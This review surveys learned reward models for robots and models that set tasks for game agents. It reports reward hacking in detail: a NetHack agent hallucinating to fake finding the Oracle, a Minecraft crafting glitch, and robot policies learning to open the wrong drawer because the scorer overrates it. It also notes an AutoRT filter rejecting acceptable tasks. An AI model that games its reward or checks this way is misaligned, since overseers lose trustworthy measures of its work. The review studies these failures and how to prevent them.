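Most robot recordings are successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them has few examples of failure. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) made failures out of successes in two ways. The first method kept the video and changed the instruction so that the two no longer fully matched, the reverse of hindsight relabelling. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini analysed each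 video and planned the alternative instructions, a smaller model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the results. The second method cut successful videos short.

The original demonstrations came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Lee and colleagues added real successes and failures from RoboArena, where people had graded robots' attempts. They trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 examples. Each model gives each whole attempt a single score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met).

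They chose this scale after tests in simulation. Agents trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as agents with the true reward, while those trained on a learned yes-or-no judgement did much worse. Five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale and are easier for people to apply consistently.

RoboRewardBench, the accompanying test, contains 2,831 attempts with human-checked labels. The table shows the average distance between a model's score and the correct one, so lower is better. All the general-purpose models are from 2025.

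| Model | All attempts | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, the base of RoboReward 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage, because it helped produce the invented failures and the human checkers saw its reasons for accepting each label. This probably does not fully explain its lead over GPT-5, since it also did better on RoboArena, where the scores originally came from people.

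Without the invented failures, the overall error of the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Its error on RoboArena hardly changed, at 0.797 without them and 0.806 with them. Part of the overall improvement may come from learning to recognise invented failures, since the benchmark contains failures of the same kind.

Lee and colleagues show three scoring mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google trained for robotics. In one video, the gripper slips to the side of a drawer handle and the drawer stays closed, but the model scores the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opens the drawer and the model gives it 2. In the third, the robot has to put a toy monkey on a towel, and the model gives it 5 while the monkey is still hanging above the towel.

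When Lee and colleagues asked the model to describe these videos, it named the objects correctly but got the decisive moments wrong. For the first video, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. Its description of the second ends before the drawer opens. For the third, it described the monkey coming to rest on the towel. These are verification mismatches, and in the first and third videos the model seems to have filled in the usual ending.

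Such mistakes matter when a robot trains on the scores. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm with one reward at the end of each attempt and tested each resulting policy 20 times.

| Source of the reward | Opening a drawer | Moving the monkey to the towel |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 5% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 45% | 10% |
| RoboReward 8B | 80% | 50% |
| A person | 90% | 75% |

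### Robometer and learning from ungraded failures

A robot may approach an object, drop it and try again, which makes it hard to label progress at every moment of a failed attempt. It is much easier to say that a successful attempt was better than a failed one. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines progress estimates with preferences between attempts.

The model learns from three kinds of video pairs. The first shows a success and a failure, or a better and a worse attempt, at the same task. The second shows two different tasks, with an instruction that fits only one. The third combines part of a successful video with a version that runs partly or wholly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. The training data include more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms and from people, and many of the robots' attempts failed.

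For each frame of a video, Robometer estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which attempt was better. For successful recordings, the target progress at each frame is the fraction of the video that has elapsed, so part of the training still treats time as progress. Training on pairs of videos encourages the model to detect failure.

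To test how much the pairs helped, the team used Kendall's τ to measure how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of attempts ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. On recordings from new scenes, τ was 0.31 with progress training alone, 0.54 when the team added training pairs made without failed attempts, and 0.64 when it included the failed attempts too. The usual measure, correlation with time, stayed between 0.93 and 0.95 throughout, so it would not have shown this improvement.

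The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of RoboReward reached a τ of 0.50 and 0.47 on the same recordings. Robometer was also better for training a real robot. On one task, success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's scores and to 55% with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. But the robot received scores during each attempt, and RoboReward is designed to judge attempts at the end.

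Robometer still cannot measure contact force or grip firmness. If an object is slipping, the score can reflect this only once the slip is visible.

### What the scores respond to

These models all produce an output called a reward, but these outputs measure different things. In their November 2026 survey, Liang and colleagues sort 114 methods into five families on this basis.

| Family | Question | Examples |
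|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | SuccessVQA, RoboReward |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | VLM-RM, GVL |
| Relative | Which is better? | RL-VLM-F |
| Temporal value | Which stage is it at, how long will it take, or how much reward should follow? | Models that predict the seconds left |
| Hybrid | Several of these at once | Robometer |

The survey comes with a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, which has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Its labels record which parts of the task are complete at each moment, and they take credit away if the robot undoes its work. Four sets of videos cover cases in which an attempt can look better than it is:

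- **Motion without effect:** The robot wipes the table, but the stain remains.
- **A broken constraint:** The robot places an object neatly in the wrong container.
- **An achievement later lost:** The robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over.
- **A missing view:** The camera does not show whether the task succeeded.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose ones. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. The tenth of attempts that Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest contained about twice as many full successes as a random selection of the same size.

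The evaluators were much worse at noticing setbacks. The last two columns of the table show how many of the setbacks each evaluator detected and how many of its reported setbacks were real, counting only the one-second intervals in which the true state of the task changed.

| Evaluator | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts (τ) | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
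| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | – |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| GVL, using Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 0.27 | 42% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, frames in order | 0.89 | 0.60 | 20% | 69% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, frames in order | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

RoboReward's low detection rate is partly due to its five-point scale, which is too coarse to register most changes. With shuffled frames, Gemini detected more setbacks but also reported many that had not happened, and it ranked attempts less well. The two prompts differ in other ways, so shuffling may not be the only cause. Shuffling prevents the model from relying on time, but it also makes it harder to follow what the robot did. Showing GPT-6.1 Sol two frames at a time raised its detection rate to 36%, but only a third of the setbacks it then reported were real.

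Broken constraints were especially difficult to detect. General-purpose models often noticed when a robot dropped something, but they were barely more likely to report a setback after it put something in the wrong place than at any other time. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.

None of the evaluators had an output for insufficient visual evidence. When the camera showed nothing relevant, most of those that compared two frames still indicated progress. Some specialised models did better with one poor camera view and two extra ones than with a single good view.

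### From ranking attempts to rewarding steps

A score used to choose the better of two finished attempts only has to rank them correctly, but a reward given at every step also has to let the learning algorithm identify which actions helped.

Suppose a robot wipes up a stain in five seconds and is scored each second, receiving 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Another robot moves an empty gripper over the table for ten seconds and receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then 0.7 for each of the remaining seven seconds. The final scores, 1.0 and 0.7, rank the attempts correctly. But if the reward each second is the score itself, the first robot earns 3.0 in total and the second earns 6.1, so the algorithm favours the empty gripper.

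Rewarding the change in the score fixes this, because the total then depends only on the first and last scores. But it also makes small errors matter more. If a task takes 50 steps, the score should rise by about 0.02 per step. If each score is typically off by 0.05, independently of the others, the change between two scores is off by about 0.07, more than three times the real change. The same error hardly matters when comparing a finished attempt scored 1.0 with a failed one scored 0.5.

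Random errors tend to average out over many attempts, which may be one reason robots can learn from Robometer's scores despite the setbacks it misses. But if the score stays high every time the shelf falls over, the error is consistent and doesn't average out, and the algorithm gets no signal that the action just before was a mistake. RoboReward detects almost no setbacks, yet it trained a robot arm well when Lee and colleagues used it only at the end of each attempt.

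Training also changes which attempts the model judges. A policy trained on the model's scores can learn to produce more of the failures that the model overrates, whereas using the scores to select from existing recordings doesn't make those failures more common. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that training a robot on Robometer's scores made it succeed more often but also act on the wrong object more often.

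## What agents learn when they optimise a model's scores

An agent trained on a score learns whatever raises the score, including behaviour its designers would not want, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent can exploit a flaw in the task's own check or a mistake by the scoring model. A model's reward can also make flaws in the task's check easier to find, as happened with Motif, which rewards a NetHack agent for game messages that a language model prefers.

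### Finding the Oracle without leaving the first level

The Oracle task gives an agent 50 points for finding a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent that succeeded, which they had trained on both these points and Motif's reward, almost never went past the first level.

Instead, the agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees other monsters as creatures from elsewhere in the game, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent then stayed close to a monster without attacking it, even if the monster attacked first, until that monster happened to look like the Oracle. The success check goes by how nearby characters appear, so it recorded the task as complete.

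Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone produce unwanted behaviour when combined. Agents trained only on the 50 points never discovered the trick. Motif's reward taught the agent to fight and survive, and these abilities let it exploit a flaw in the task's check. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody should assume an environment is free of such flaws just because earlier agents failed to find them.

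They also describe a similar flaw in Baker and colleagues' Minecraft experiments. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item appears in the inventory although the player has not made it. The reward program counted this as obtaining the item. One agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, so it didn't have the real table it needed to make a pickaxe.

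Klissarov and colleagues fixed the NetHack task by counting success only if the agent was not hallucinating. Motif's agent still found the Oracle under this check, though less often. Rewording the language model's prompt also led the agent to go down the dungeon as intended. This second fix is less reassuring because the two prompts meant nearly the same thing, and their wording didn't indicate which one would lead to the trick.

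### Mistakes in the model's own judgement

In the NetHack case, the language model's preferences were reasonable, but the task's check for success was flawed. When a model also judges success, an agent can exploit the model's mistakes. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm on a vision-language model's yes-or-no judgements of whether it had completed a nut-assembly task. The model often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

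RoboReward gave full marks for picking up the wrong object, which had a similar effect on a real robot. The scores also determined when each attempt ended, so a mistaken full mark cut the attempt short and reinforced the robot's error. On a two-stage task, Liang and colleagues found that the success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward's scores and rose to 70% with Robometer's.

Measuring the success rate would reveal these failures. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues describe a failure that is easier to miss because the success rate rises at the same time.

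### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The simulator supplied these labels, which the reward models never received.

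The policy had learned from demonstrations. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts, and each attempt was scored once, at its end. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
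| RoboReward 8B's score | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion, from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Each figure has a margin of error of three to five points, so training on true completion had no clear effect on wrong-object failures. The policy, task and training method were the same throughout, so the difference came from the reward. Wrong-object failures increased in all five Robometer runs and in three more that Luo and colleagues ran later.

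The published recipe rewards estimated progress at every step and treats an attempt as finished once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of failures involving the wrong object passed that threshold, compared with 73% of real successes.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm and cabinet without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on true completion in 10.0%. The 95% interval for the 14.2-point gap between the two trained groups runs from about 4 to 25 points, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the gap uncertain. Success rates, in the same order, were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, but there were too few trials to establish that Robometer had improved success on the real robot.

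### Why both outcomes become more common

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Suppose the starting policy produces behaviour i with probability pᵢ and the behaviour scores rᵢ. Training looks for new probabilities qᵢ that maximise

Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ − β Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The first sum is the average score, the second is the KL divergence, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one behaviour to another gains nothing. This requires rᵢ − β ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) to be the same for every behaviour, which gives

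qᵢ = pᵢ exp(rᵢ/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each behaviour's old probability by a factor that grows with its score. The table applies this to the drawer task with β = 0.3 and illustrative scores close to Robometer's actual averages.

| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score/0.3) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.60 | 7.39 | 1.271 | 35.5% |
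| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.58 | 6.91 | 0.975 | 27.2% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.95 | 1.338 | 37.3% |

Success scores higher than opening the wrong drawer, yet both become roughly twice as common. When the reward has only a weak influence, an outcome becomes more common if its score is above the average of the outcomes it competes with. Here that average is 0.32, because most attempts achieve little and score low. Both outcomes replace some of these low-scoring attempts.

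Luo and colleagues observed this in a second version of the task, with a different layout and starting policy. They compared the same 512 test situations before and after each of five training runs. Across the five runs, only 45 attempts changed from success to opening the wrong drawer. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways, 302 changed to success and 189 to opening the wrong drawer.

Optimising the scores more strongly does not quickly solve the problem. With β = 0.1, the shares in the example would be about 57%, 38% and 4%. Strong optimisation can also reduce success if wrong-object failures get the highest scores. In one run of a simpler set-up, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sources of random variation, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

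The formula only reweights behaviour that the starting policy already shows, whereas training can also create new behaviour. Using the starting policy's actual attempts and scores, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Across all eight Robometer runs, success rose by an average of 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2.

### How a good accuracy figure hides the problem

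A common test of a reward model is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was only 0.539, barely better than chance, when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures.

The overall figure is high because 352 of the 424 failures were of other kinds, and Robometer separated those from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average:

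(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

This qualifies an earlier result. In three simulated tasks, RoboReward (Lee et al.) found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the performance of robots trained on its scores. Average accuracy probably predicts how often a robot will succeed, but it is little use for detecting an uncommon failure that the model scores highly.

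Luo and colleagues tested what Robometer was responding to by keeping the images and changing the instruction. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero. When it was "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer could evidently detect that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer. RoboReward also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin. This is a verification mismatch, in which the score indicates that the robot followed the instruction when it acted on a different object.

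### Predicting the problem before training

The formula uses only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could make predictions with it. They tested the predictions on a task in which a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so the relevant comparison was between stacking the target and stacking the decoy.

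Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second position. Position affected the score more than the choice of cube when the decoy was almost the same red as the target, but less when the decoy was blue. Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training.

| Target's position | Decoy | Predicted effect on decoy stacks | Before training | After training |
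|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated decoy stacks, so Robometer's scores caused the increase. Just swapping the two cubes made the harmful reward useful.

Developers can apply the same reasoning before training. They run the starting policy once, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score the attempts with the reward model. In the drawer task, training will probably make wrong-object failures more common if their average score is higher than the average for all other attempts. In the stacking task, the comparison is with the average for target stacks.

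Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, and it gave the right answer in all of them. In seven, they made the prediction before training. The check used between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video if no simulator is available.

The check works only if someone knows which failure to look for and works out what it competes with. The starting policy must also produce that failure at least occasionally. Running an untrained NetHack agent would not have revealed the hallucination trick, because the trick depended on abilities the agent acquired in training. The evidence for the check comes from only two tasks, both with wrong-object failures.

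### Removing credit for the wrong object

When the check predicts a problem, the reward has to change. Luo and colleagues changed it by altering the images that Robometer receives. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named objects as they were, and renders the images again. If the robot wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images show it beside a drawer that has not moved, and Robometer scores the attempt accordingly. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while successes scored about the same as before.

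Training on these scores raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, nearly matching the results of training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused harm, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. The two sets of policies had about the same success rate.

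Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. This rule failed badly in the drawer task. The starting policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, and training under the rule reduced successes to 25 of 512.

The repair needs no labels, but it does need a simulator that can restore and change past states, so it cannot score a robot's attempts when training takes place in the real world. It also works only if the instruction names the objects that should move. "Clear the table" does not name them, so the program would put everything back and hide the robot's work.

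### Other remedies

Stopping training early reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. In the second version of the drawer task, a quarter of the training raised success by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7, while the full training raised them by 8.4 and 3.8.

Robometer and RoboReward both did better in tests when their training data included failures, but they still gave high scores to attempts that used the wrong drawer. In their survey of robotic reward models, Liang and colleagues explain that a success detector can reject only the kinds of failure that its negative examples cover, unless it can connect the instruction to the right object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the same action on another object in the scene, but did not test this.

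In the second version of the drawer task, training the agent on the output of a small success classifier raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier had been trained on 384 labelled attempts at the task. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave no further benefit. The classifier is reliable but specific to one task, so it lacks the main advantage of a general reward model, which is that nobody has to label attempts for each new task.

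In simulation, Gumbsch and colleagues needed only three to ten demonstrations per task, which they cut into clips that ended at different moments, mostly before the task was complete. One vision-language model judged the clips, and another rewrote the judge's instruction to reduce its errors, giving far more weight to avoiding false reports of success than to recognising real ones. An instruction that made the judge always answer "no" would score almost perfectly, so they repeated the search several times and kept the best result. Robots trained with the new instructions learned better than those trained with other prompted judges. However, clips from successful demonstrations mainly helped stop the judge from reporting success too early, and included few if any examples of a robot completing the right action on the wrong object.

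An even simpler method is to set a stricter threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced false reports of success on 40 hand-labelled attempts. This works when the judge gives its wrong "yes" answers lower probabilities than its correct ones. In the drawer task, however, RoboReward's average score was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both successes and wrong-object failures, so a threshold would do little to separate them.

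Ensembles use disagreement between several reward models as a warning. *Policy Optimized Text-to-Image Pipeline Design* (2025) trains its reward models on different parts of the data and gives no reward when their scores differ too much. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists ensembles among the remedies proposed for language-model training. Ensembles should catch errors that only some of the models make, but they would be less useful for the drawer task, where Robometer and RoboReward both gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer.

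## Training loops in which models set the tasks and mark the attempts

In the drawer experiments, people chose the task and a model only scored the attempts. An agent learning a new game needs a supply of tasks as well as a way to score attempts at each one. In SIMA 2's self-improvement loop, which Google DeepMind described in late 2025, Gemini models provide both.

The loop starts with an agent that can already play other games. *SIMA 2* explains that the agent first learned from recordings of human players, then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a saved game, an instruction and a program to check the result. People explored the games and suggested many of these tasks, and the SIMA Team dropped any that a person could not finish in time. The loop is meant to let the agent learn a new game without this human work.

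### One cycle of the loop

The task setter, a Gemini model, follows the game as it runs and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from the current state, such as "gather the berries" when bushes are nearby. The agent, a fine-tuned Gemini model, receives the instruction and the video frames and plays with a keyboard and mouse. A third Gemini model scores the video of the attempt from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as a success. The agent then trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2*, the stored attempts can also help train the next version of the agent.

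The judge's prompt includes a rubric that scores whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. An agent that wanders around the camp before gathering the berries should score lower than one that walks straight to them. The SIMA Team calibrated the rubric on a small set of recorded attempts. People had compared these in pairs and picked the better one, and the team adjusted the prompt to make the scores agree with their preferences.

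Such pairs test whether a judge ranks attempts correctly, not whether its scores are too high or too low. If a judge gives 80 to a success and 65 to a failure, it has ranked them correctly, but a threshold of 50 would count both as successes. Agreement with human preferences is therefore good evidence that higher scores mean better play, but weaker evidence that 50 is the right threshold.

The task setter can also receive the judge's scores and set more tasks in areas where the agent does badly. Unlike ELLM and OMNI, SIMA 2 relies on the task setter to determine what the agent needs to practise. Developers can change the task setter's prompt to shift the practice towards, for example, building.

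### Progress in an unfamiliar game

The main test used ASKA, a survival game in which the player builds a Viking village. SIMA 2 had never trained on it. The game has been available only since June 2024, so Gemini had probably learned much less about it than about Minecraft.

In the first experiment, the SIMA Team used a fixed list of tasks instead of a task setter, to compare scores between rounds of training. The tasks included picking up sticks, sleeping in the shelter and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At first, the agent scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. It eventually did so on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours. It had learned, for example, to find a rain collector and put out a campfire.

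The scores in *SIMA 2* for these tasks come from the same kind of judge that supplied the reward, so some of the increase could reflect behaviour that the judge overrates. Training on Robometer's scores, for example, led robots to open the wrong drawer more often. Because the rubric rewards directness as well as completion, a person who looks around before gathering berries may score lower than the agent without being any worse at gathering them. The SIMA Team's programs for checking success also covered tasks in ASKA, and their results before and after self-improvement would have been more convincing than the judge's scores.

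A test of progress through the game provides better evidence. In this experiment, the task setter chose the tasks and was prompted to concentrate on skills such as gathering resources, crafting and building. The agent struggled at first with ASKA's crafting menu, which is unlike those in its training games, but learned to use it after the task setter gave it extra practice. A person then told the agent to advance through the technology tree, the sequence in which players obtain new tools and buildings. The improved agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

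Building a shelter requires real progress in the game, so a generous judge could not have produced this result. But the person's instructions supplied much of the plan, and a helpful instructor can rephrase a request or suggest an easier step. The agent had clearly learned to carry out more of the steps, though the result doesn't show whether it could have worked out the route to a shelter by itself.

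### Practice in generated worlds

The SIMA Team also ran the loop in worlds generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that turns a text description or an image into a scene the agent can move through. The agent trained on tasks in urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team tested it on tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

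The improvement in natural scenes shows that the agent had not just memorised the urban ones. The higher scores could still reflect errors by the judge, because the same kind of model scored both sets and could overrate the same behaviour in a forest as in a street. Most of the tasks involved navigation, so the result provides little evidence about whether an agent could learn crafting or combat this way.

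Google DeepMind has since released a successor to Genie 3, which Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, describe as having more advanced physics and more natural human motion. These improvements might allow agents to practise a wider range of skills. For its later work on game-playing agents, the company has chosen a much longer game, EVE Online, which is set in space and has an economy and alliances that its players have developed over more than 20 years. Moufarek and Bolton (2026), in *From Atari to EVE Online*, describe plans to begin with an offline copy, and list continual learning, memory and planning over weeks or longer among the abilities the game requires. SIMA 2 remembers only a short stretch of recent play, so it would need considerable changes to meet these demands. Moufarek and Bolton give no new results for the self-improvement loop.

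Another Google DeepMind project relied on code, which is closer to Voyager's method than to SIMA 2's repeated training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, the agents wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and used an estimated $520 worth of tokens.

### Proposing tasks for a fleet of robots

Robots cannot restart from a saved state after a mistake, and their mistakes can damage things or hurt people. Three projects have tried parts of the loop on physical robots. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a large fleet of robots whose tasks were proposed by models. *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOAR, in which a model both proposes tasks and judges the attempts, and the robots' policy trains on the results. *Self-Improving Embodied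 Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) describes robots trained on a model's prediction of how much longer a task would take.

| | AutoRT | SOAR | Ghasemipour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 53, with over 20 at once | 5 | 2 to 4 per experiment |
| Practice | 77,000 attempts in 7 months | About 120 robot-hours | 8 to 20 hours per experiment |
| Human work | One person for every 3 to 5 mobile robots | Choosing objects and listing possible tasks | One person watching all the robots |
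| Success before and after | 0% to 12.5% (picking up), 10% to 30% (wiping) | 28% to 57% | About 63% to 88% (blocks), 63% to 85% (banana) |

AutoRT's robots drove around offices, kitchens and cafeterias. Wherever one stopped, a VLM described the scene and a language model proposed tasks. The language model's prompt included a "robot constitution", a list of rules about avoiding harm to people, staying away from sharp or fragile objects, and respecting the robot's limits, such as having only one arm. Given the same rules in a second prompt, the language model then checked each task and either rejected it or assigned it to one of three controllers: a person using remote control, a simple program for picking things up, or RT-2.

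Ahn and colleagues checked 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes and found 31 that were unsafe or infeasible. The filter caught 17 of these but also rejected 28 acceptable tasks, so the share of acceptable tasks rose only from 88% to 93%. The 14 bad tasks it missed were all proposed to human operators, who refused them. The rules made a much larger difference in scenes set up with people, sharp objects or lifelike toy animals. Without rules in either prompt, only 15% of the tasks that passed the filter were acceptable, compared with 83% when both prompts included them. Even with the rules, 5 of the 30 tasks that passed were unacceptable, so the robots still needed human supervision.

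AutoRT collected varied data but had few successes to learn from. The simple picking program made about 95% of the attempts and succeeded 21% of the time, while RT-2 succeeded less than 5% of the time in these unfamiliar settings. People succeeded 82% of the time. The robots did not learn as they worked, but Ahn and colleagues later used the data to train RT-1, an earlier Google robot model. After training, RT-1 had three more successes in 24 attempts at picking things up and two more in 10 at wiping, too few to show much.

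### Learning from attempts that a model misjudged

In SOAR's training loop, models both set the tasks and mark the attempts, but people limited which tasks the models could propose. For each of ten table-top scenes, they chose the objects and listed tasks the robot could physically do. Without such a list, SOAR's open VLM, CogVLM, might suggest opening a microwave that the robot could not reach.

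GPT-4 turns each task on the list into a yes-or-no question. For "put the green block into the brown bowl", the question is whether the block is in the bowl. If CogVLM answers no, the robot can attempt the task. After the attempt, CogVLM can answer the same question about the final image, and yes now means success. Among the tasks available, SOAR chooses the one with the highest value of

√(log(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1))

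where nᵢ is the number of times the robots have attempted task i, and N is the total number of attempts at all the available tasks. Since N is the same for each of them, the system always picks the task with the fewest attempts. Most tasks also have an opposite, such as taking the block out again, so the robots could practise for hours without anyone resetting the scene.

When Zhou and colleagues checked 546 attempts by hand, they found that CogVLM had accepted every successful attempt, but that only 63% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded. Together with its overall accuracy of 79%, these figures imply that it accepted about a third of the failed attempts.

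SOAR tolerates these errors because its policy takes images as goals instead of sentences. An image-editing model receives the instruction and the current camera image and generates a picture of how the scene should look a little later. The robot has 20 steps to match the picture, then receives a new one. During training, the goal is an image of a state the robot actually reached, which is a form of hindsight relabelling. Suppose the robot fails to open a drawer but CogVLM accepts the attempt. The recording still shows how to move the arm to where it ended up. A policy that takes sentences as goals would learn the failed movement as the way to "open the drawer".

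Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy on six tasks. The image-goal policy rose from 33% to 58% after training on data from the same scene, and to 65% with data from all ten scenes. The sentence-goal policy rose from 0% to 32% with same-scene data and to 28% with data from all ten. The image-goal policy was clearly better overall, but it started from a much higher level, and the gains from same-scene data were similar, at 25 points for image goals and 32 for sentences. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that policies improve more from the robots' practice when their goals are images.

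The robots become better at moving objects during SOAR's training, but the image-editing model and CogVLM, which interpret the instructions, do not change.

### Rewarding a shorter predicted time to success

Ghasemipour and colleagues did not use a model to invent tasks. A program drew instructions of a chosen kind, such as pushing one block to another, and they concentrated on the reward. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter VLM on human demonstrations to do two things: choose the next action and predict how many steps remain until the goal. If d(o, g) is the expected number of steps from observation o to goal g, the reward for an action at step t is

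r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

Suppose a robot is inserting a peg into a socket. If an action lowers the prediction from 40 steps to 37, the reward is 3. If the robot then drops the peg and the prediction rises to 60, the reward is −23. An attempt counts as successful when the prediction falls to a very small number.

The prediction is based on how long the demonstrators took, so V = −d is their value function for a task that costs one point per step. The reward can then be split in two:

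r = (1 − γ)V(oₜ₊₁) + [γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)]

Here γ is the discount factor, set to 0.9. The term in square brackets is reward shaping, a standard way to give an agent earlier feedback without changing which policy is best. The term outside the brackets is higher in situations from which the demonstrators would soon have finished. The robot therefore learns to finish faster than the demonstrators did while staying in situations they handled well.

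In the main experiment on real robots, one person watched three or four of them for about 20 hours and stepped in mainly when a block fell off the table or a robot's blocks needed shuffling. Policies trained on 20% and on 80% of the available demonstrations both started at about 63% success, so quadrupling the demonstrations made almost no difference. Practice equal to about 3% of the demonstrations raised both to about 88%.

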